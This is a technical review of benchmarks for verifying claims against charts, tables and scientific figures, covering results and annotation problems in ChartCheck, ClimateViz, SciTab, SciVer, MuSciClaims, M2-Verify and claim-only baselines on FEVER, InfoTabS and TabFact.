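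The DePlot and DeBERTa pair got 82 percent of the claims about bar charts right, 77 percent for pie charts and 62 percent for line graphs. Both approaches scored lower on charts with legends than on charts without them. The pair fell from 75.2 to 65.3 percent, and MatCha from 65.2 to 56.8. This is probably partly due to the difficulty of matching colours to names, but charts with legends also tend to contain more data. The pair scored only 50 percent on images that contained several charts, which are common in scientific papers.

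Akhtar and colleagues also found errors in the tables DePlot produced. DePlot invented axis labels when the originals were missing or hard to read, confused similar colours on non-white backgrounds, repeated rows and missed data points. The second model is not given the chart, so it cannot detect these errors.

Students rated 100 of GPT-4V's explanations. They found more than 90 percent very readable, but gave about half of them one of the two lowest marks for factual accuracy. One explanation treated 45 percent as "more than half". GPT-4V's labels were right about 73 percent of the time, so at least a fifth of its answers probably had the correct label but a badly flawed explanation.

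### Later scores on ChartCheck

The 2024 models in Islam and colleagues' tests, including GPT-4V, all had F1 scores between 68 and 74 on ChartCheck. In *MEVER*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a system that finds the evidence, checks the claim and writes an explanation. It scored lower, with a macro-F1 of 64.3 when it received the correct chart and caption.

Two other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that their system made little use of the charts. It scored 61.6 when they removed the images and left only the captions. It scored 64.1 when it had to find the evidence itself, even though the right chart was missing from its top three results for about a third of the claims. Its score would have dropped far more in both tests if it had depended on reading the charts.

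In the same tests, GPT-4o scored 43.9 on ChartCheck, while its predecessor GPT-4V had scored above 70 in the earlier papers. The two labels are about equally common, so guessing would score about 50. GPT-4o's low score therefore probably reflects the prompt or the way the researchers extracted the answers more than how well it reads charts.

Zhang and colleagues also built AIChartClaim, which has 1,200 claims about 300 charts from AI papers. Their system got 67.3 percent of the claims about ordinary bar charts right, but only 56.3 percent of those about bar charts with printed values, which ought to be easier to check. Only 16 charts in the dataset are of the second kind, so a few claims could account for the difference.

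### ClimateViz: expert charts and three labels

In ClimateViz, Su and colleagues used 2,896 charts from climate institutions, mainly the Climate Reanalyzer website and the UK Met Office. More than two thirds are line graphs. For each chart, volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research, wrote captions and at least one true claim that required statistical reasoning. Two experts kept the claims that were correct and that a reader could check from the chart alone. This gave 15,100 supported claims.

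Su and colleagues had GPT-4o alter true claims to produce the 19,504 refuted claims and most of the 15,258 labeled "not enough information".

| New label | Change | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Reverse the trend | Winters in Wales have become warmer since 1890 | Winters in Wales have become colder |
| Refuted | Exaggerate | Spring sunshine in Northern Ireland has risen slightly | It has risen significantly |
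| Refuted | Swap the measure | England had about 186.6 hours of sunshine in August 2021 | England's average maximum temperature was 186.6 hours |
| Not enough information | Generalise | Florida was about 3°F warmer than normal in April 2015 | A coastal region was about 3°F warmer than normal |
| Not enough information | Replace the measure | The average anomaly was about 3°F | The maximum anomaly was about 3°F |

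Another language model checked that each refuted claim contradicted the original, and experts reviewed all of the altered claims, but some are still odd. A claim that gives a temperature in hours can be rejected without looking at the chart. Florida is a coastal region, so a careful reader could call the generalised claim supported. A system that disagrees with such labels may still be reading the chart correctly.

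The explanations in ClimateViz are small knowledge graphs, averaging six to eight triples per chart. For a chart about Greenland, they include (cumulative mass loss, contributes to, sea level rise) and (sea level rise, amount, 14 mm), with notes on the years covered and the margin of uncertainty. GPT-4o extracted the triples from the chart, its caption and the supported claims. The dataset has no triples for refuted claims, so it lacks reference explanations of why a chart contradicts a claim.

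Su and colleagues tested models with the chart and caption alone, and again with DePlot's table added. The scores below are for models that gave only a label. "Examples" means the prompt included six solved claims, two for each label.

| Model | Chart | Chart and table | Chart, with examples | Chart and table, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 76.2 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3 | 60.8 | 67.3 | 77.8 |
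| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.8 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| o3 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4 | 47.2 | 54.5 | 79.4 |
| People | 89.3 | 92.7 | – | – |

Adding the table that DePlot made from the chart helped the three open models a lot when the prompt also included examples. Without examples, the table hurt more often than it helped. Conversion errors are unlikely to be the main reason it hurt. Su and colleagues checked 50 of DePlot's tables and found 29 fully accurate and 8 with serious errors, and DePlot did best on line graphs, the most common type in the dataset. Adding examples lowered Gemini's score by 19 points, while Llama scored twice as high in its best setting as in its worst. Differences this large suggest that the form of the prompt mattered at least as much as the ability to read charts.

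The best result came from o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, when it also had to write triples explaining its answer. It scored 84.6 percent from the chart alone, compared with 59.3 percent when it gave only a label. The paper lists 85.7 percent for Gemini in another setting, but that is probably a misprint, because the macro-F1 beside it is 57.3. o3's best score is not far below the human score of 89.3 percent, although Su and colleagues describe models as far below people. The human score comes from 150 claims, so its margin of error is about five points either way. o3 fell to 67.5 percent when the prompt included examples, so its best score may not be typical.

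### Format Matters: the same data as a table and as a chart

GPT-5-mini scores about 96 percent on TabFact, which uses tables, and o3 scored between 59 and 85 percent on ClimateViz, which uses charts. This gap is almost no evidence that charts are harder, because the benchmarks differ in subject, claim writers and number of labels, and the scores come from different models. Even ChartFC and TabFact differ in which claims they include. In *Format Matters*, Ho and colleagues removed these differences by giving each model the same claims and the same data as both tables and charts.

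Ho and colleagues extended two datasets. One of them, SciTabAlign, is a version of SciTab without its ambiguous claims, and has 372 claims about 136 tables from computer science papers. They could automatically turn 70 of these tables, covering 162 claims, into charts. The other tables had empty cells, unclear units or text in place of numbers. They drew each of the 70 tables in four ways: as a bar chart in colour, as a bar chart with patterns instead of colours, as a line chart, and as a bar chart with the methods and measures swapped between the axis and the legend. Where a claim mentioned "Table 4", they changed it to "Figure 4", and they called the resulting dataset SciTabAlign+.

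The second dataset, ChartMimic, pairs charts with the code that drew them. Ho and colleagues extracted the underlying data tables from the code for bar and line charts. Four researchers then corrected the tables and wrote one supported and one refuted claim for each suitable chart. The resulting dataset, ChartMimic+, has 152 claims about 76 charts.

The evaluation covered 12 open multimodal models from four families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the table as text or the chart as an image, and had to reason step by step before answering. The scores are macro-F1, and the chart column for SciTabAlign+ averages the scores for the four kinds of chart.

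| Model | SciTabAlign+ table | SciTabAlign+ chart | ChartMimic+ table | ChartMimic+ chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.6 | 39.9 | 73.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 68.8 | 52.5 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 49.8 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 35.2 |
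| LLaVA-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 61.4 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 32.6 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 18.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On each dataset, 11 of the 12 models did better with tables than with charts. On average, scores were 15 points lower with charts on SciTabAlign+ and 11 points lower on ChartMimic+. A model that gives every claim the same label has a macro-F1 of about 33 when the labels are balanced, so InternVL3-1B's 18.0 probably means that it often failed to give a usable answer.

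The size of the gap between tables and charts depends on the claims and charts. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the gap was 18 points on SciTabAlign+ and two points on ChartMimic+, and the latter is well within the margin of error for 152 claims. The claims in SciTabAlign+ come from authors who were describing a table, and may depend on small differences between numbers. The charts in ChartMimic+ were originally charts, and people wrote the claims while looking at them.

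The style of the chart mattered much less than the change from table to chart. The 12 models averaged 53.0 on coloured bar charts, 51.9 on line charts, 51.3 on the swapped charts and 50.4 on the bar charts with patterns. Models always scored higher with both the table and the chart than with the chart alone. Adding the chart to the table helped some models and hurt others. On SciTabAlign+, InternVL3-38B rose from 82.4 with the table alone to 88.8 with both, while LLaVA-34B fell from 56.7 to 37.1.

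Ho and colleagues had two master's students label 50 examples to check whether the charts were bad, with one apparently working from the tables and the other from the charts. They scored 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts. The two-point difference is not meaningful with 50 examples and different people, but the high chart score shows that the charts contained the necessary information. The best model was close to the students on tables and almost 30 points behind them on charts.

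### Does skill with tables carry over to charts?

Ho and colleagues also correlated each model's results on tables with its results on charts, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They conclude that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters show only a weak correlation, and so do not transfer their skill between tables and charts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a correlation of 0.13 on the coloured bar charts and 0.30 on ChartMimic+, and InternVL3-1B was slightly below zero on both. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.66 on ChartMimic+, and large models also had weak correlations on SciTabAlign+, such as 0.34 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the coloured bar charts.

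Low accuracy may explain much of this. The correlations seem to compare the labels a model chose. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that the model errs equally often on each, and that its mistakes on charts have nothing to do with its mistakes on tables. If it is right with probability a on tables and b on charts, the expected correlation is

(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If the mistakes were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.68 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using macro-F1 scores on ChartMimic+ as rough stand-ins for a and b. The measured correlations were 0.81 and 0.30. Both are higher than these estimates by a similar amount, so the small model's weak correlation is not good evidence that it keeps the two skills more separate than the large one does.

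### What the comparison isolates

If a model checks the same claim against the same data, first as a table and then as a chart, a lower score on the chart must come from how the data was presented. Comparing scores on TabFact and ChartCheck can't show this, because any gap might come from harder claims or worse labels.

However, the experiment does not show whether charts themselves are harder than tables, because the models received the tables as text and the charts as images. A model could lose points because it cannot judge the height of a bar, or because it reads any image less well than text. Testing the models on images of the tables would separate these explanations. If they did as well on these table images as on the text, the difficulty would lie in the charts themselves.

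The 12 models are also all open models from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between tables and figures has narrowed in newer models. The tables and charts contained the same data, but the tables showed it more precisely. In a table, 62.4 and 62.1 are visibly different, while on a chart without printed values they are two bars of almost the same height. Tables are therefore better evidence for claims that depend on such a difference, for people as well as for models.

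## What is added by tables and figures from scientific papers?

Scientists write papers for other specialists, so a reader often needs more than the numbers to check a claim against a table or figure. The reader may have to know what an abbreviation stands for, whether a high score is good or bad, or what a standard experiment measures. Readers need much less of this knowledge to check claims against Wikipedia tables or the charts in ChartCheck.

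Five benchmarks cover most of the work on this kind of evidence. The last column gives the best score when each one came out.

| Benchmark | Source of the claims | Labels | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEM-TAB-FACTS (2021) | Crowd workers, with corrections by researchers | 3 | – | 84.5 (60 models combined) |
| SciTab (2023) | Papers, with alterations by a language model | 3 | 84.7 | 64.8 (GPT-4) |
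| SciVer (2025) | Experts in computer science | 2 | 93.8 | 77.7 (o4-mini) |
| MuSciClaims (2025) | Papers, with alterations by graduate students | 3 | – | 72 (o3 and o4-mini) |
| M2-Verify, medicine (2026) | Language models working from papers | 2 | – | 73.0 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| M2-Verify, other fields (2026) | Language models working from papers | 2 | – | 68.1 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |

The figures for SciVer are accuracy, those for SEM-TAB-FACTS are micro-F1 and the rest are macro-F1, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest.

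### What a reader has to know already

One claim in SciTab compares the "productivity" of an item called A with random chance. The table has no column called "productivity", but its caption shows that "Prod." stands for it. The reader has to know that random chance means 50 percent here, find A's value of 57.5 percent and subtract. Lu and colleagues found that 12 percent of the steps in checking SciTab claims used the caption or the article, and another 5 percent used specialist knowledge, such as how precision relates to recall. Claims took almost five steps on average and 11 at most.

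SEM-TAB-FACTS includes a table with nested headers from a study of smoking and e-cigarettes among young people. One of its cells contains only "21 (52.6)". According to the column header, the first number is a count of people and the second is the percentage who started smoking. To find out which people, the reader has to combine the row label with a heading further up the same column. A program that treats only the first row and first column as headers would miss this.

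Figures often have several panels, and the caption may be the only guide to what each one shows. MuSciClaims includes a claim from a biology paper that the Atg-9 mutation suppresses PTLA without fully restoring it, and that this indicates other processes also influence PTLA. According to the caption, the relevant panel, D, tracks the survival and development of animals after "L1 arrest", a pause that newly hatched roundworms enter when they have no food. Even a reader who can follow every line in the panel needs some knowledge of biology to judge whether the result points to other processes.

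### From claim to panel to verdict

An example from SciVer combines these demands. The claim is that a method called HiGen-FT is more accurate than HiGen-Va on all types of questions in the TriviaQA dataset. The evidence is a bar chart of both methods' results on three sets of questions.

1. Find the panel. The claim names TriviaQA, so the results for the other two sets are irrelevant.
2. Match the terms. The claim mentions accuracy, but the caption describes the bars as "Exact Match" values. Someone in the field will know that this is the share of answers identical to the expected one, and so a form of accuracy.
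3. Identify the bars. The legend links each colour to one of the two methods.
4. Compare the bars for each type of question. HiGen-FT is ahead on questions about people, places, entities and descriptions, but behind on those in the category "Other".
5. Decide. The claim covers all types, so one exception is enough to refute it.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the strongest open models in the SciVer tests, found the right part of the chart and assigned a colour to each method. It then reported that HiGen-FT's bars were all higher and labelled the claim "supported". It had misread one of the five pairs of bars, which would not have affected the label if the claim had been about most types of questions rather than all.

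### Three labels for claims about journal tables

SEM-TAB-FACTS tests whether a system can tell if a journal table supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Wang and colleagues took tables from open-access Elsevier journal articles and paid workers to write five supported and five refuted claims about each. A second round of workers checked the labels and grammar, which left about 4,500 of some 10,000 claims. Most of the others were removed because of errors in English. Three of the researchers then corrected the claims in the test set. In a trial on 102 claims, all three chose the same label for 97, and this agreement is the closest the dataset has to a human score.

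Nineteen teams entered the contest on the dataset. The contest also had a separate task of selecting the cells that justify a verdict. The winner, King001, combined 60 models, including 20 copies of Tapas and 20 of Table-BERT. It scored 84.5 with three labels and 88.7 without the undecidable claims. A single Table-BERT scored about 48 with three labels. Five other teams, with scores of up to 92.6, appear on a separate leaderboard because they had either adjusted their models after looking at the test tables or described their systems too briefly to rule this out.

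"Unknown", the dataset's term for "not enough information", was by far the hardest label. On average, the teams on the main leaderboard recognised 82 percent of the supported claims, 66 percent of the refuted ones and 33 percent of the unknown ones. They labelled more than half of the unknown claims as supported, especially when a claim shared words with the table.

The training data probably explain much of this. They contained no undecidable claims, although a fifth of the test claims were undecidable, so the teams had to create their own. One method was to pair a table with a claim about a different table. Such claims are easy to recognise because they share few words with the table, and a model trained on them can learn to treat shared words as a sign of support. The team that entered Tapas also removed a column that a claim needed, which is closer to the real problem.

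### Claims from the papers themselves

SciTab tests whether systems can check claims that scientists make about tables in their papers. Scientists describe what they think their results mean, while crowd workers who have to write ten claims about a table tend to count its rows or pick out its largest value. A graduate student selected 872 claims from 1,301 passages about tables in computer science papers. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, then reversed the meaning of each claim with as few edits as possible. It also wrote new claims about the tables, and students kept those that could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the table.

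Models trained on Wikipedia tables did badly on real claims from scientific papers. Tapas scores 81 percent on TabFact, but the version trained on TabFact scored 50.3 on SciTab with two labels, which is no better than guessing. Tapex scored 56.1. Lu and colleagues note that SciTab's claims are longer and that its tables usually have headers for rows as well as columns. GPT-4 did much better, scoring 78.2 with two labels and 64.8 with three. A trained student scored 92.4 and 84.7, but on only 40 and 60 claims, so the second figure could easily be off by nine points.

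Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help, and neither did having InstructGPT write a program for each claim. Lu and colleagues examined 50 claims that the programs got wrong. Half of the errors came from using the wrong cells, 22 percent from ambiguous claims, and 20 percent from mistakes in arithmetic.

With three labels, GPT-4 often gave a verdict on undecidable claims, while InstructGPT often declined to judge claims that could be decided from the table. Some of GPT-4's errors may be defensible. Lu and colleagues attributed 40 percent of the undecidable claims to missing background knowledge, either of the field or of the rest of the paper. A model that has this knowledge might reasonably reach a verdict, but its answer would count as an error on SciTab.

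Later work suggests that the difficulty comes more from the claims than from the tables. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SciAtomicBench, a set of 2,568 supported and refuted claims about tables from computer science, materials science, medicine and finance. GPT-4o wrote the claims and people checked them. The computer science tables come from the same collection as SciTab's, but GPT-4o scored 90 percent on SciAtomicBench's claims about them and 55 percent on the two-label version of SciTab.

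The 55 percent is probably too low, because the older GPT-4 scored 78 in Lu and colleagues' tests, but even 78 is well below 90. Claims may be easier for GPT-4o to check when it wrote them itself, and its instructions were to avoid vague expressions, which scientists use freely. Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to break the work into steps such as finding a cell or comparing two numbers. With 350 training examples, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 63 to 86 percent on the finance claims, but only from 58.5 to 59.2 percent on SciTab.

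### Combining text, tables and charts

SciVer tests whether a system can combine evidence from several parts of a paper. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind SEM-TAB-FACTS) built it from 1,113 computer science papers from the autumn of 2024. For each claim, an expert saw three tables or charts with the surrounding text, and had to write a claim that required at least one of the three and that the text alone could not settle. To make a refuted claim, the expert introduced an error into a supported one. A second expert labelled each claim independently and agreed with the first 94 percent of the time.

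The claims fall into four types. The table compares people to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and to Mistral-Small-3.1, the best of the open models.

| Type | What it requires | People | o4-mini | Mistral-Small-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reading one piece of evidence | 100 | 85.0 | 74.8 |
| Parallel | Reading several pieces side by side | 95 | 80.6 | 66.0 |
| Sequential | Using one conclusion to reach the next | 90 | 77.6 | 68.6 |
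| Analytical | Applying knowledge of the field | 90 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| All | | 93.8 | 77.7 | 71.3 |

The claim about HiGen is direct. A parallel claim, about two planning algorithms, is refuted by a chart of collisions and a table of settings. An analytical claim is that running more simulations improves a game-playing method in every game. A chart refutes this by showing that performance eventually got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

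The human scores come from two experts who each judged ten claims of every type, so the drop from 100 to 90 amounts to two mistakes. The model scores are more reliable, but they don't show that analytical claims are the hardest. Several open models did best on analytical claims, possibly because general knowledge of computer science is enough to guess what a paper probably found.

Across the 21 models, scores ranged from 48.8 percent to 77.7 percent. Eight of the smaller open models scored below 58 percent, not far above guessing. Models also did worse when a claim needed more pieces of evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 100 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B to see what went wrong:

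- In 32 percent, it failed to take account of all the relevant evidence.
- In 21 percent, it misread a chart or table.
- In 17 percent, it failed to connect the steps of its reasoning.
- In 12 percent, it relied on the text and neglected the table or chart.
- In 10 percent, it misunderstood a technical term or relied on irrelevant knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the irrelevant material mattered by giving two models only the evidence that experts had marked. Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 70.2 to 75.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini from 63.8 to 73.3 percent. Both still got about a quarter of the claims wrong, so most of their difficulty was in reading the evidence and reasoning about it.

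### Figures from physics, chemistry and biology

The charts in SciVer are mostly ordinary graphs of results. MuSciClaims tests a wider range of figures, including microscope images and diagrams of chemical reactions. To build it, Lal and colleagues took sentences that cite a single figure from papers in *Nature Physics*, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Cell*. They kept 505 that the figures clearly supported, then had graduate students alter each one to contradict its figure. The students reversed a direction ("high" to "low"), swapped the two sides of a comparison, changed a number, or broke the link between an observation and the conclusion drawn from it. In the altered Atg-9 claim, the mutation "enhances" PTLA.

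Three people checked a sample of the altered claims and agreed that all of them contradicted the originals. They compared one sentence with another, so their check doesn't show that the figure refutes the altered claim. Lal and colleagues rely on the paper to describe its own figure correctly. This is reasonable for papers in leading journals, but it leaves the dataset without a human score. Lal and colleagues note that even a professor could not judge the reasoning in every field the dataset covers.

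The next table gives the percentage of claims with each label that five models recognised, along with their macro-F1.

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74 | 61 | 79 | 72 |
| o4-mini | 84 | 57 | 76 | 72 |
| InternVL3-38B, answering at once | 79 | 64 | 68 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 89 | 47 | 64 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 86 | 25 | 61 | 55 |

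All five models were worse at recognising contradicted claims than supported ones. GPT-4o missed three quarters of the contradictions. Reasoning did not reliably fix this, although on TabFact it had largely stopped Qwen3-32B from accepting false claims. When InternVL3-38B had to reason before answering, the share of contradictions it caught fell from 64 to 30 percent. Lal and colleagues suggest that training teaches open multimodal models to describe images more than to reason about them.

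The best models did much worse in physics than in biology. o3 had a macro-F1 of 77 on biology claims and 54 on physics claims. In a sample of 100 o3 errors from across the dataset, the most common cause was a lack of specialist knowledge, at 27 percent. In 23 percent, o3 missed or misread something in the figure, and in another 23 percent it read the data correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Another 17 percent came from giving too much weight to either the caption or the figure.

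Models also made some more basic errors. Lal and colleagues asked simple questions about the biology figures, such as how many days the data covered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models tested on these questions, answered about 78 percent correctly.

### Medical images and sixteen fields

M2-Verify is large enough for researchers to compare fields and train models on it. Ansari and colleagues gave a language model each figure with its caption and a paragraph that cites it, and asked the model to write a claim that this material supported. They then used other prompts to produce the refuted claims. About 16,000 of the claims concern medical papers, and the rest concern papers in fields such as mathematics, economics and physics.

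The medical claims include seven kinds of alteration. The table shows how often two small open models gave the correct label after each one.

| Alteration | Example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | No evidence of a condition → evidence of it | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| Certainty | "Suspicious for" → "diagnostic of" | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Number | A tumour of 2 cm → 4 cm | 79.0 | 37.7 |
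| Diagnosis | Cancer → infection | 74.8 | 37.4 |
| Description | Significant swelling → minimal swelling | 74.8 | 35.3 |
| Location | Thalamus → basal ganglia, another part of the brain | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| Comparison | A is greater than B → B is greater than A | 48.2 | 21.4 |

Changes to the location or comparison in a claim are the hardest to detect, probably because the altered claim remains medically plausible and only the image can refute it. In one example, InternVL3-8B failed to identify from an X-ray whether part of a gastric balloon was in the stomach or had moved into the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The scores for changes to certainty mean little, because all six models scored exactly 50.0, 66.7 or 83.3, which suggests that the test had only about six such claims.

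InternVL3-8B missed most of the altered claims, yet its micro-F1 on the medical papers was 76.8, higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 71.3. It probably scored higher because it accepted most claims in a test where most are supported. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be more useful to a doctor or reviewer looking for errors.

Differences between fields were smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's macro-F1 ranged from 65.0 in high-energy physics to 72.9 in quantitative finance. Training on M2-Verify improved scores a great deal. For example, Llama-3.2-11B gained 29 points in mathematics.

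Label quality limits what these scores can show. Ansari and colleagues had two experts judge each of 200 claims without seeing the label. The experts agreed with each other on 79.6 percent of claims in general science and 65.4 percent in medicine. If chance agreement is one half, kappa is about 0.59 for general science and 0.31 for medicine, compared with 0.75 for TabFact. Several models agree with the medical labels more often than the experts agreed with each other.

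A larger group of experts saw the labels and judged whether they were correct. They accepted 84.9 percent of the medical labels. Ansari and colleagues attribute the increase from 65.4 percent to the easier task, but some experts may have just deferred to the labels. In general science, they accepted 79.2 percent. If they were right to reject the rest, a perfect system would score only about 79 percent there, and a model that scored higher would be reproducing labeling errors.

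### Scores from newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models would very likely do better. On SciClaimEval, which also uses tables and figures from papers, the strongest baseline had been o4-mini. *SciTrue* (Bao and Wang, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Gemma-4-31B both beat it, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did better still.

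The problem is not yet solved. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system that judged each claim and its evidence separately had a pair accuracy of about 74 percent.

Newer scores on SciVer and MuSciClaims are not always comparable with the original ones. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains models to use tools for examining figures and tests them on both datasets with only two labels, so its MuSciClaims scores cannot be compared with the 72 that o3 and o4-mini reached with three labels.

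### When is a margin large?

Scientists often describe results in words that have no exact meaning. Suppose a table gives method A a score of 71.3 and method B 69.8. The table clearly supports the claim that A did better, but whether A won "by a large margin" depends on how much scores vary between runs and how big improvements in that field usually are. A's inventors might call the margin large, while B's inventors might use the same two scores to call their method "competitive" with A.

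In a sample of 60 refuted claims from SciTab, a third were refuted because of a wrong "approximation word", so their labels depended on whether a description of size was fair. The people who checked the altered claims had a kappa of 0.63 across all kinds of claim, and agreement on the vague ones alone was probably lower.

Some benchmark designers exclude vague claims. For SEM-TAB-FACTS, Wang and colleagues told claim writers to avoid subjective words such as "best" and "seldom", and reworded many sentences taken from the articles because the table could not confirm every part of them. One such sentence described "considerable variation" between and within countries. Lal and colleagues kept only claims that the figure supported unambiguously. Many of their alterations also reverse a direction, so a reader can usually reject the altered claim without deciding how large an effect has to be.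 By contrast, one of M2-Verify's standard alterations to medical claims changes "significant" to "minimal".

SciVer includes some vague claims, but its only labels are "supported" and "refuted". One such claim is that HtmlRAG, a method for giving web pages to a language model, "excels" compared with earlier methods, and that its way of trimming pages is designed to help with "multimodal contexts". Experts labelled the claim "supported", citing a table of scores and a paragraph about the trimming. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "refuted", with the explanation that the scores were better but no evidence linked them to the trimming.

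Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to consider all the evidence, although the model had discussed both the table and the paragraph. They had also instructed the model to treat a claim as incorrect if there was any ambiguity or missing evidence. The model's answer arguably fits those instructions better than the label does, and a cautious reviewer might well have given the same answer.

SciTabAlign, which Ho and colleagues used to compare tables with charts, avoids such disputes by leaving out SciTab's ambiguous claims. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the benchmark barely tests how a system handles claims that reviewers argue about.

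## Can a system get the label right without looking at the evidence?

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label FEVER claims without the evidence that determines the correct label. The three labels are equally common in the test claims, so guessing would score 33.3 percent. BERT scored 61.7 percent, only about eight points less than the leading system from the first FEVER contest, which read the evidence.

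Researchers call a system that labels claims without seeing the evidence a claim-only baseline. It can beat guessing because it may have learned in training that certain words tend to go with a certain label, or whether the claim itself is true. Both methods can fail, as an example from Schuster and colleagues shows. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019, so a system that associates "failed to" with false claims would have mislabelled it before then. A system that relied on older knowledge would still have labelled it true after her win.

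### Phrases that give the label away

To find the telltale wording, Schuster and colleagues looked for pairs of words that appear mostly in refuted claims. They ranked the pairs by local mutual information, which is high for a pair that is both common and closely tied to one label:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)).

Here w is the pair of words and l is the label. p(l | w) is the share of the pair's appearances that are in claims with that label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. If the pair doesn't help predict the label, these two are equal and the logarithm is zero. p(w, l) is how often the pair and the label occur together, and multiplying by it keeps rare pairs from ranking highest. A pair that appears only once, in a refuted claim, looks like a perfect predictor but has no practical use.

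| Words in the claim | Refuted, training claims (%) | Refuted, development claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83 | 90 |
| yet to | 90 | 96 |
| refused to | 87 | 97 |
| failed to | 88 | 96 |
| only ever | 86 | 82 |
| unable to | 88 | 95 |

The same phrases go with the same label in both the training and test sets, so a model that learns them in training scores higher on the test. FEVER's annotators seem to have used phrases such as "failed to" and "yet to" to negate claims without just adding "not".

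Schuster and colleagues also tested how much world knowledge contributed to the claim-only scores. InferSent, an older type of sentence classifier, scored 57.3 percent when trained with word representations learned from large amounts of text and 54.1 percent with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. The team concluded that world knowledge was probably not the main reason for the claim-only scores. This is convincing for InferSent but less so for BERT, which had been trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence.

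RoBERTa, a newer model, gave a similar result on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, found that it scored 61.5 percent from the claim alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence. When they dropped the claims labelled "not enough information", leaving only supported and refuted claims, the claim-only score rose to 79.1 percent.

### Writing false claims from scratch

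How easily a system can guess a claim's label from its wording alone depends a great deal on how people made the false claims. InfoTabS's workers wrote their false sentences from scratch. They were discouraged from simply adding "not", but the sentences still contained cues to the label. Gupta and colleagues found that BERT scored 63.5 percent without the infobox, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A much simpler classifier that used only the words and pairs of words in each sentence scored 60.6 percent.

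With the infobox, BERT scored 63.5 to 64.0 percent, depending on how the researchers wrote out the rows, so the evidence barely helped it. The infobox helped RoBERTa-large much more, raising its score from 60.5 to 75.1 percent.

Gupta and colleagues do not list the words responsible. Opinion words are likely among them, because an infobox rarely contains anything that could settle an opinion, so a subjective sentence is usually neutral. This can't be the whole explanation, because their models did only about three points better on neutral sentences than on the next-best label. People probably also have habits when they invent false sentences, such as changing certain kinds of detail.

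Claim-only BERT fell to 49.7 percent on α2, the test set in which experts reworded sentences to swap the labels "true" and "false", but it still scored 16 points above guessing. The experts left the neutral sentences unchanged, so the model could still use any wording that marked a sentence as neutral.

Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large with the infoboxes randomly swapped, so that each sentence came with the wrong one. It scored 65.1 percent. They recommend comparing later systems with this score instead of with guessing. RoBERTa-large's best score is 10 points above this baseline and 42 points above guessing.

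### Rewriting true claims

People wrote most of FEVER's false claims by altering true ones, so rewriting true claims does not by itself prevent cues that reveal the label. TabFact's workers also rewrote true claims, but under stricter rules. Chen and colleagues told them to change words, phrases or sentence structure while keeping the original's style and length, and did not allow them to reverse a claim by adding "not" or "never". TabFact's supported and refuted claims both average 13.8 words.

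BERT scored 50.5 percent on TabFact without the table, which is no better than guessing. It scored 51.0 percent on simple claims and 50.1 percent on complex ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later got only about 52 percent from RoBERTa, a stronger model, without a table.

The rules probably helped, but the subject matter may have helped as much. "There are three different incumbents from democratic" sounds as likely as the same claim with "two", whereas many false statements about a famous person sound odd. Memory was also of limited use to BERT, because many claims don't identify the event they describe, and Chen and colleagues replaced any phrase that matched the table's caption with a placeholder.

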